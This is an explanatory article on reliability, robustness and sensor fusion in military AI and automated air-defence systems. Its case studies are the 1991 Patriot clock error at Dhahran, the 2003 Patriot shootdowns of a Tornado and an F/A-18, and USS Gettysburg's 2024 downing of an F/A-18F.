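# Robustness in military AI: combining sensor data, adapting quickly, and how this differs from reliability

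## What reliability, robustness and sensor fusion mean

In military artificial intelligence (AI), robustness is a system's ability to keep performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings differ from those it was designed for or trained on. Armed forces use AI to find aircraft and ships, recognise vehicles in images and warn crews of incoming missiles. These systems often merge measurements from several sensors, such as a radar, a camera and a radio receiver, into one estimate of what is there and where it is. Engineers call this sensor fusion, and they call the running estimate for one object a track.

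Reliability, the older and narrower term, is the probability that a system performs as specified for a stated time under stated conditions. The conditions matter most in war, because an enemy works to change them. The US Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) lists such changes, including destroyed platforms, broken communication links and sensors that an intruder has fed bad data. The Army still wants accurate conclusions from whatever information is left.

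### Reliability as a probability over time

Elliott (2022), in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, a set of slides from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, defines reliability as the probability that a system performs correctly during a specific length of time. The simplest mathematical model assumes that failures arrive at a constant average rate, written λ. The probability that the system runs without failure up to time t is then

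R(t) = exp(−λt)

For example, a radar that fails on average once in 500 hours of running has a λ of 0.002 per hour. Its chance of running through a 24-hour watch without failing is exp(−0.048), or about 95%. Over 100 hours, the chance drops to exp(−0.2), or about 82%.

A constant failure rate implies that age makes no difference, so a radar that has already run for 1,000 hours is as likely to survive the next watch as a new one. This is a fair approximation for electronics in mid-life, but a poor one for bearings or batteries.

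Reliability applies to software only indirectly. Software fails when it receives an input that it handles wrongly, not because it wears out, so its failure rate depends partly on its surroundings. Suppose an image classifier mislabels one vehicle in 1,000 in clear air and one in five through smoke. On a test range where smoke hides 1% of the vehicles, its error rate is about 0.3%. On a day when smoke hides 60% of them, the rate is about 12%. Both figures correctly describe the same software's reliability, each for its own conditions.

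British policy calls those conditions the operational design domain, meaning the operating context for which developers designed the system. In its directive on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside this domain or guarantee error-free behaviour inside it.

### How official definitions of robustness differ

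Official documents do not agree on where robustness belongs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) introduced five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Under the last of these, systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Robustness is thus a part of reliability in British usage, and so is security. The 2024 directive explains the oddity by noting that the principle uses the word reliability "in its broadest sense". It then gives the narrower senses:

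- reliable: the AI operates correctly, which means that its behaviour meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria, even if nobody can predict every output;
- robust: the AI can handle inputs outside its intended design and respond appropriately;
- secure: the system has protection against accidental loss of data and against hostile action, and its links to other systems do not open a way in.

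NATO's 2021 AI strategy also places robustness under its principle of reliability, which calls for explicit, well-defined use cases and makes the safety, security and robustness of AI subject to testing. The revised strategy that NATO announced in July 2024 builds on the earlier one and aims to advance the same principles (NATO, 2024). A NATO research paper instead treats robustness separately, as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances.

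The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) likewise gives robustness a separate entry, defining it as the ability to maintain the intended level of performance "under any circumstances". Its entries for reliability and robustness overlap, however. The working group's suggested measures for reliability include performance on data unlike the training data and resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered, both of which most engineers would file under robustness. The usual reliability measures, failure rates and numbers of faults, appear under another heading, dependability.

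The British and European definitions also differ in substance. The British one requires an appropriate response to a strange input, while the European one requires undiminished performance. A camera system that stops naming vehicles in thick fog and reports "unknown" to its operator may well meet the first requirement, but it does not meet the second. Such a system is of little use to a commander who needs targets identified in fog, but a commander who fears a wrong identification may prefer it to a system that keeps guessing.

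No test could show that a system performs well under all circumstances. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) propose a more usable approach, in which every claim of robustness names what is being assessed, the behaviour it must maintain, the criterion for acceptance and the change in conditions. One of their examples is a classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when images carry random noise of a stated severity. Evidence for that claim does not show that the classifier copes with blur or fog, still less with an enemy who deliberately alters the images. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), who examined the robustness requirement in the European Union's AI Act, similarly concluded that robustness depends on the context and the aspect of performance in question, rather than being a fixed property of a system.

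### Resilience and adaptation

Resilience is the ability to recover performance after losing it. The UK Ministry of Defence describes it as managing and recovering from failure, and notes that the 2022 principles did not mention it. The European Defence Agency measures it by the mean time to recovery, and uses the same quantity in its formula for availability, the share of time in which a system is ready for use:

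availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery)

Availability differs from reliability because it also depends on repair time. The radar with a mean time to failure of 500 hours has an availability of 99% if technicians need five hours to restore it, and 91% if they need fifty. Its chance of running for 24 hours without failing is 95% in both cases, because R(t) does not depend on what happens after a failure.

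A system adapts when its conclusions, its weighting of sensors or its trained model change in response to new conditions. Adaptation can help make a system robust or resilient, but it can also do harm. The UK Ministry of Defence lists as one of the main challenges of military AI that some systems may behave unpredictably "as they learn and adapt over time".

### The wider reading of robustness

Some writers on military AI use "robust" more broadly, to mean that a system must also combine several sources and revise its conclusions quickly when the evidence changes. The Army Research Laboratory comes close to this when it describes a shared battlefield picture that should withstand failures, work around broken communications and still yield accurate conclusions. *Measuring Robustness*, a training card for British project teams that came out of a collaboration with the Defence Science and Technology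 Laboratory, also comes close. It calls for fallback mechanisms or adaptive features, such as switching to a predefined safe mode or referring to a human operator, and for tests against conflicting signals and spoofing, the sending of false signals that imitate genuine ones.

There is a good argument for including quick adaptation and sensor fusion in the meaning of robustness. Much of what a military system tracks is moving, so the system must constantly revise its estimates to perform steadily. If an aircraft turns and its track continues straight, the track is soon wrong, however stable it looks on the screen. Combining sensors helps because an enemy who can blind a single radar would find it harder to blind a radar, a camera and a radio receiver together.

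One objection to defining robustness as quick adaptation is that it merges robustness with resilience. A companion card, *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, does this openly, explaining robustness as the system's resilience when it operates beyond its expected conditions. For example, of two air-defence systems under jamming, one might keep the right identity on a friendly airliner throughout, while the other labels it hostile for eight seconds and then corrects itself. Both adapt quickly, and a mean recovery time of eight seconds would look excellent in a report, but a crew can launch a missile at the airliner in that time.

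The objection is right about measurement. A buyer given a single "robustness" score cannot tell whether it describes errors the system avoided or errors it repaired. The acceptance criterion that Owotogbe and colleagues want in every claim is a workable way to separate the two. If a system discounts a jammed radar before its track error exceeds the permitted limit, it was robust, and if it does so afterwards, it was resilient. The classification also depends on where one draws the system's boundary, because the radar in this example has failed but the track may not have.

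Adaptation is still important, but its speed needs to be measured separately, against how soon someone will act on the conclusion. Advocates of fast adaptation also tend to leave out a requirement in *Measuring Robustness* that adaptive responses stay within the bounds of intended behaviour, so that flexibility does not reduce predictability.

### Sensor fusion in three steps

Whether several sources really make a system more robust depends on how it combines them. The work has three steps.

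The system first matches measurements that belong to the same object. It predicts the current position of each existing track, measures the distance from there to each new report, and divides that distance by the expected error in it. Systems commonly accept reports within about three times the expected error as candidate matches and treat anything further away as a different object. For two sensors with typical errors of 30 m and 10 m, the expected error in the difference between their readings is √(30² + 10²), or about 32 m, so the limit is about 95 m. Aircraft 600 m apart are easy to distinguish under this limit, but two that are 80 m apart both fall inside it, and the software has to pick a pairing or keep several open until later measurements show which is correct.

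Next comes position. The standard method is inverse-variance weighting. "Error" here means the standard deviation, written σ, a typical distance between the reading and the truth, and the variance is its square. Each reading receives a weight in proportion to one divided by its variance, so a precise sensor counts for far more than a coarse one:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

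If two sensors have errors of 30 m and 10 m, their variances are 900 and 100 m², and their weights are 0.1 and 0.9. If the coarse sensor gives a range of 1,040 m and the fine one gives 1,000 m, the combined estimate is 1,004 m, with an error of √90 m, or about 9.5 m.

Adding the coarse sensor improves accuracy by half a metre over the fine sensor alone, so it adds little in good conditions. It is valuable when smoke or jamming makes the fine sensor unusable, because the system still has a position accurate to 30 m. Average accuracy in ordinary tests will barely reflect that benefit.

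The remaining step is identity, where the usual tool is Bayes' rule. In its odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the odds that an unknown aircraft is hostile, judged from the place and time alone, are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The crew sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers in code, and receives no reply. If a hostile aircraft never replies correctly and a friendly one fails to reply 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20, and the odds become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. If the aircraft's speed and height are also three times as probable for an attacker as for a friend, the odds rise to 60 to 9, or 87%.

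If interference blocks half of all friendly replies, a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of only 2. With the same speed and height, the final probability is then 40%, so the aircraft is more likely friendly than not. The sensor data are identical in both cases, but the missing reply is now weaker evidence. A system that still used the old ratio would report 87%.

### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that the error sizes (or likelihood ratios) are known, the errors are independent, and the matching is correct. The table uses the sensors with errors of 30 m and 10 m, keeps the weights at 0.1 and 0.9, and breaks one assumption at a time. The formula gives the same reassuring figure in every row.

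| Situation | Error according to the formula | What is really the case |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 9.5 m | 9.5 m |
| Haze raises the fine sensor's error to 100 m | 9.5 m | About 90 m |
| The two sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 9.5 m | About 10.8 m |
| The sensors observe two aircraft 80 m apart | 9.5 m | The estimate is centred 8 m from one aircraft, and the other has no track |

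The haze reduces the accuracy of the position estimate the most. The system would do better to ignore the fine sensor and rely on the coarse one, with its 30 m error, but it still gives the degraded reading 90% of the weight. This can happen without any fault in the fine sensor. If its specification covers only clear air, it is still working as specified when haze degrades its readings.

Even the seemingly mild correlation in the table makes the combined estimate worse than the fine sensor alone. With these weights, that happens once the correlation exceeds about 0.19. A typical cause of correlation is a shared input. If two sensors on a ship both rely on the ship's navigation to place what they observe, one navigation error shifts both readings together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent sources wrong at once. It affects estimates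 of identity more than estimates of position, because likelihood ratios multiply. If a second display only relays the speed and height that the radar already supplied, and the software counts them again, the 87% in the earlier example becomes 95% without any new evidence.

The mismatch in the last row puts the identity evidence for both aircraft on a single track. A friendly reply from one aircraft can then count as evidence that the other is friendly, or a suspicious manoeuvre by one can count against the other. The mismatch looks harmless if only the position is checked.

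In each of these cases, a test engineer could bench-test the sensors and software one by one and find every component within its specification. High reliability figures for the parts therefore do not limit how large the error in the fused result can be. The Patriot air-defence missile system failed in 1991 and 2003 in ways that the failure rates of its parts alone do not explain.

### Three speeds of adaptation

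The quickest kind of adaptation is revising an estimate, which takes seconds or less. Each new measurement moves the track by an amount set by the weighting formula, which treats the old estimate as if it were another sensor's reading. If the track has an error of 9.5 m and the new reading an error of 30 m, the new reading receives 9% of the weight. That suits an aircraft flying straight. If the aircraft turns sharply, the track lags behind it, so designers let the track's assumed error grow between readings. Allowing for 40 m of unpredicted movement raises the new reading's weight to 65%. The track then follows turns well, but it follows false readings just as closely.

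Identifying an aircraft involves the same trade-off. A system that gives great weight to past observations resists a brief deception but is slow to respond to a real change. After long observation, the odds that an aircraft is friendly may be 1,000 to 1. A new piece of evidence that is 20 times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one lowers those odds only to 50 to 1, and it takes three such pieces to reverse the conclusion.

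Different parts of one machine also update at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a small drone whose object detector handles about 30 camera frames a second, while its three-dimensional map updates about twice a second and its motion sensors may deliver 1,000 readings a second. Its route planner runs about ten times a second, using the latest output from each. Half a second is a long time for a map of moving objects, because a car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 10 metres between updates.

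Reweighting a sensor takes seconds to minutes. The software compares each sensor's readings with those of the others and lowers the weight of any sensor that differs too much. In the haze example, correct reweighting would cut the error from about 90 m to about 29 m. Larger faults take less time to detect. A tenfold rise in the fine sensor's error shows within a handful of readings. A rise from 10 m to 15 m is hard to distinguish from the normal scatter of a second sensor with an error of 30 m, so detecting it takes several hundred readings, or roughly ten minutes at one reading a second.

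When two sensors disagree, working out which one is wrong takes a third source or some sign from the sensor itself, such as a fall in signal strength. If an enemy has fed the same false position to two out of three sensors, a simple majority rule will discount the correct one.

Retraining a model takes days or more. It becomes necessary when the model never learned to recognise what it now encounters, such as a new type of vehicle or a familiar one under unfamiliar camouflage, because no weighting of its existing outputs will help. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that the data in use differ from the training data. Elliott warns in his slides that drifting data will degrade performance over time and that adversaries will adapt to a system's weaknesses. Before the model goes back into service, someone has to collect and label examples of the new conditions, retrain it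 and check the result.

A retrained model has to be checked on more than the new examples, because training on new data can erase what it had learned before, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. For the purposes of R(t), a retrained model is a new system, so a failure rate measured on its predecessor does not apply to it.

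## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

Patriot is a mobile US Army air-defence system that finds targets with a ground radar and shoots them down with guided missiles. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile because of a timekeeping error. This was mainly a failure of reliability. In 2003 Patriot units in Kuwait and Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, mainly because of failures of robustness. In both wars Patriot used rule-based automation, software that follows rules engineers wrote in advance, rather than machine learning.

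### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 Americans. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, did not fire. The US General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, confirmed that a software problem was the cause and explained how it worked in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

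When Patriot's radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar then processes only the echoes from a small area, called the range gate, around that point. If an object turns up there, the system treats it as a confirmed Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the target.

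The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software had to multiply by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endlessly many digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too small by a factor of 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. The error therefore grew with running time:

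clock error = running time × 2⁻²⁰

After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, it came to about a third of a second. GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the shift reached half the width of the gate, and Patriot could no longer track a Scud. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times as far. GAO's distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, the final shift would be nearer 575 m, still far too large for Patriot to track the missile.

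The slow clock caused this failure only because a software update was incomplete. As Skeel pointed out, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are slow by the same amount, the error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. To cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but not in all of the half-dozen places that needed it. The software then subtracted an uncorrected time from a corrected one, and the whole accumulated error went into the prediction. A regression test, which repeats earlier tests after an update, could have caught this, but only if it ran for many hours.

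The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February, its Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the gate had moved by 20% after eight hours. The Israelis had attached recorders to their Patriots, which US commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, a 20% shift after eight hours means a 50% shift after 20 hours. Army officials did not make that calculation, and they assumed that other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

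They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the computer every few hours would have prevented the problem by setting the clock back to zero. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

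### Why Dhahran was mainly a reliability failure

Alpha Battery failed because of a fault in its own calculation, not because of anything about the Scud or its surroundings. The fault depended on how long the computer had been running, which is the variable t in the reliability function R(t). If the crew had restarted the computer an hour before the attack, the radar would have looked for the same missile in the right place.

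Patriot's chance of tracking a Scud fell to almost nothing after the system had run for about 20 hours, and a restart fully restored it. The software aged, which software normally does not do. Because the failure was predictable to within a few hours, a constant failure rate would have described it badly.

The failure at Dhahran could instead be called one of robustness, because the system could not handle a change in how people used it. Reliability applies only under stated conditions, and the Army was using Patriot outside them. Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. They had also designed it against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, whereas Scuds flew at about Mach 5. On a strict reading, Alpha Battery's failure was not a failure of reliability, because nobody had promised that the system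 would work for 100 hours.

That reading is defensible, but it puts too much weight on the original specification. The Army itself chose the new conditions when it placed batteries in fixed positions to defend against Scuds, and it should have updated the required running time and tested for it. The test would have needed only a long run and a comparison of two times, without jamming, deception or unusual targets. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

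With a correct clock, Alpha Battery could have fired at the Scud, but it might still have missed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how well Patriot performed against Scuds.

### How Patriot came to treat a Tornado as a missile

In 2003 the Army again used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending; eight engagements were confirmed successes and one was a probable success. The Board noted that the battalions "operated reliably". It also reported that Patriots had fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three aircrew, and that in a third a US aircraft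 had fired on a Patriot battery.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, ZG710, which was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

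The computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Two kinds of IFF query could have corrected the mistake. Mode 4 is encrypted, and the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not answer. The inquiry concluded that the most likely cause was a power failure in the aircraft's IFF system, which might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The aircrew had checked their switches and did not know anything was wrong. All coalition aircraft were also using Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.

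The missing reply may also have seemed like stronger evidence than it was. Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile already included the lack of an IFF response. A crew that saw the missile symbol, sent a query and got no reply could easily treat this as separate confirmation, although it was partly the same evidence.

The battery also received little information from other units. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it contacted its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly even without a working IFF. It also suspected that the poor connection had made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) concluded that the battery depended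 on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed.

The aircraft might have survived if the crew had waited to fire, because according to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Patriot could revise its classification, but not within the minute the crew believed they had. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

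### The loss of the F/A-18

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official account. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told a command centre, which also designated it as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made operators elsewhere more confident that the aircraft was a missile, and the command centre ordered a launch.

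John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and led a later study of the incidents, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that radar interference had created a track where there was no missile. After the Tornado loss, commanders had started keeping launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired at once. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its own seeker picked out the F/A-18 instead.

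In both accounts, operators acted on a missile that did not exist, but the accounts differ on what the radars had detected and whether anyone meant to fire. The official summary did not explain how operators could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. Hawley's account does, though it is one specialist's reconstruction.

If the official account is right, better links between units would not have been enough to save the F/A-18, because information from other units misled the crew that shot it down. The crew that shot down the Tornado had lacked such information. Two Patriot batteries with similar radars and software are likely to make similar mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a battery and a different kind of sensor.

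Such evidence was hard to get in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that people tended to assume that Patriot, airborne warning aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely shared and matched their tracks. In practice, the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were inadequate, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

### Why software can meet its specification and still be wrong

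The British inquiry criticised the criteria for recognising missiles but reported no malfunction in the software that applied them. If a test engineer had fed the Tornado's flight path into the computer with no IFF reply, the computer would have passed the test by classifying the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, as its specification required.

Patriot's specification suited a different kind of war. The Defense Science Board described the system's operation as largely automatic, a design appropriate for heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

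Bayes' rule shows why this ratio matters. Suppose that a missing IFF reply is 20 times as probable from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, and that a suspicious flight path is 50 times as probable. If the two are independent, they multiply the odds by 1,000. In a heavy attack, with as many missiles as friendly aircraft, the odds that the object is a missile become 1,000 to 1. If the starting odds are 9 to 41,000, the same evidence gives a probability of only about 18%. These likelihood ratios are invented, and a count of sorties is only a rough guide to what any one battery sees, but evidence strong enough to justify firing during a heavy attack can still leave an object probably friendly when missiles are rare.

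The Patriot's failure rate would have looked excellent in a reliability report, hiding the problem. If each of the 41,000 flights had passed each of about 60 Patriot units, there would have been roughly 2.5 million encounters, and two shootdowns would be a rate of less than one in a million. The Board instead concluded that with so many encounters, even very improbable errors could kill people.

The Tornado loss can reasonably be called a reliability failure too. The inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch, so a more reliable power supply would probably have saved the aircraft. But missing replies were a known hazard, because Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A robust identification process would have allowed for friendly aircraft that failed to reply, particularly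 when so many friendly aircraft were flying.

### Comparing the remedies

Engineers fixed the Dhahran failure by correcting a calculation. They could state the right answer exactly, and GAO checked the correction by working through the key calculations itself. The new software's only tactical drawback was that a battery had to shut down for an hour or two to install it.

No single correction would have dealt with the 2003 incidents. The proposed remedies fell into three groups:

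- classification: criteria based on the missiles expected in the particular war;
- information: a repaired Mode 4, an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and better sharing of tracks between units;
- procedures: safe corridors for returning aircraft, closer coordination of airspace, and more control by operators, with new displays and training to support it.

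Several of these measures have drawbacks. Narrower criteria could miss an unfamiliar missile, and a crew that waits for more evidence has less time to stop a real one. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force took the most cautious approach and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a crew to request permission. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles arrived, so the rule was not tested against them.

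The standby procedure introduced after the Tornado loss shows that a new safeguard can also fail. According to Hawley, the procedure added a human check but left the automatic mode unchanged, so an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not made training substantially longer, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

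## USS Gettysburg, 2024: identifying aircraft with degraded sensors

On 22 December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Both aircrew in the first jet ejected and survived. As in the 2003 Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado, the people who decided to fire saw no identification reply. But this time much of the faulty equipment was on the ship that fired, and it had been failing for weeks.

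In a redacted report released in December 2025, Navy investigators blamed training, teamwork and the captain's judgement more than the equipment. The published findings do not involve machine learning. Aegis, the ship's combat system, uses conventional software to merge radar, IFF and data-link reports into tracks. A machine-learning classifier working from those tracks would have received the same faulty inputs.

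### The night of the shootdown

The cruiser Gettysburg directed air and missile defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On the evening of 21 December, the group carried out its first strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the incident.

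The timeline below comes mainly from *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), which draws on the redacted report. The end of the data-link outage and the last entry come from Air Force Times. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time, three hours behind Yemen, so the shootdown falls on 21 December in some accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters take off to defend the group, all with working data links |
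| 17:11 | An E-2D radar aircraft takes off and starts the network for sharing radar data |
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports losing its data link, which stays down until just after 21:00 |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons and start back; the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
| 21:09 | Two warships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft lands; defending fighters, tankers and the E-2D stay up |
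| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 to 23:25 | Gettysburg announces an engagement and fires at the leading jet |
| About 40 seconds later | Gettysburg fires at the second jet |
| Until about 23:30 | Nobody on the strike group's staff orders the cruiser to stop |

The leading jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, was flying at 300 knots at 2,000 feet. It had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The other jet was five nautical miles behind, at 5,000 feet. Jets preparing to land fly low and towards the carrier, much as an anti-ship missile would.

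The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists several things that happened at once as the aircraft returned: a change of watch in the cruiser's combat information centre, a helicopter landing that reduced the ship's radar coverage, an IFF malfunction and a fault in the E-2D's radar. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the incoming operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. People on Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

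The crew of the second jet saw the first missile explode and another turn towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg had also tracked a third friendly jet as a threat but did not fire at it.

### What each fault did to the picture

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' descriptions of the faults. Each fault affected the three steps of sensor fusion (matching, position and identity) differently.

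US ships and aircraft exchange tracks over Link 16, a radio data link that each aircraft also uses to broadcast its own position and identity. Gettysburg's link had "noticeably degraded" and dropped out many times in the days and hours before the shootdown. During a dropout the ship's radar can still supply an aircraft's position, so the ship mainly loses the identity that the aircraft broadcasts. When the link returns, the software has to match each broadcast to a radar track again, which is harder because an aircraft flying at 300 knots covers about 9 km a minute.

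The long outage that evening ended more than two hours before the shootdown, so it cannot be the only reason the identities were missing. The investigators still listed a problem with the Link 16 position messages among the ship's deficiencies.

The IFF display sometimes showed old replies, which the report calls "stale IFF video". Even a genuine reply, once it is old, appears where the aircraft used to be. The software or the operator may then fail to match it to the aircraft that sent it, which makes a friendly jet seem not to have replied. The old reply could also be matched to a missile passing near that position, which would make the missile look friendly.

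At other times the display omitted Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF that succeeded the Mode 4 used in 2003. This leaves position and matching intact but removes the best evidence of identity. When no Mode 5 reply is shown, an operator cannot tell whether the aircraft failed to reply, the ship failed to send a query, or the display omitted the reply.

IFF replies also failed to match tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. The reply and the track may both be correct but not linked to each other. The track then has an accurate position but no identity, which better radar data would not supply.

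Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* how such faults might combine. His account is unofficial and predates the report's release. He says that CEC was not working at all that night. According to Eyer, at least one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. The ship then shut down a large part of its radar to protect the helicopter, and when the radar found the jet again, an operator labelled it a missile. If this is right, Gettysburg had already identified the aircraft correctly but lost the identification when it lost the track.

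Eyer also writes that Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before a launch and blocks the missile if it receives a valid reply. A fault that loses replies would disable this safeguard without warning. He blames the ship's command-and-decision software and says Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position messages and electronic-warfare reports all tended to get stuck there. This would be a common-mode failure, since three seemingly separate sources of identity would depend on one faulty program. Navy officials have confirmed software problems in Aegis and in how it worked with IFF, but they have not confirmed Eyer's detailed explanation.

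### The Navy's emphasis on training, backup and cohesion

The Navy's official summary of the case, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training between the cruiser and the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. It does not mention the faulty sensors.

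Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew did not help plan the strikes and had only a few printed slides from the briefing, which omitted the plan for the defending fighters. During the evening, commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the group, which surprised the cruiser's captain. The crew therefore had a poor idea of which friendly aircraft were flying, quite apart from what their screens displayed.

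Forceful backup means that people who see a mistake speak up and persist until someone acts. The investigators concluded that personnel across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Eyer gives a possible example, saying that one operator on Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Saying it aloud might have stopped the launch.

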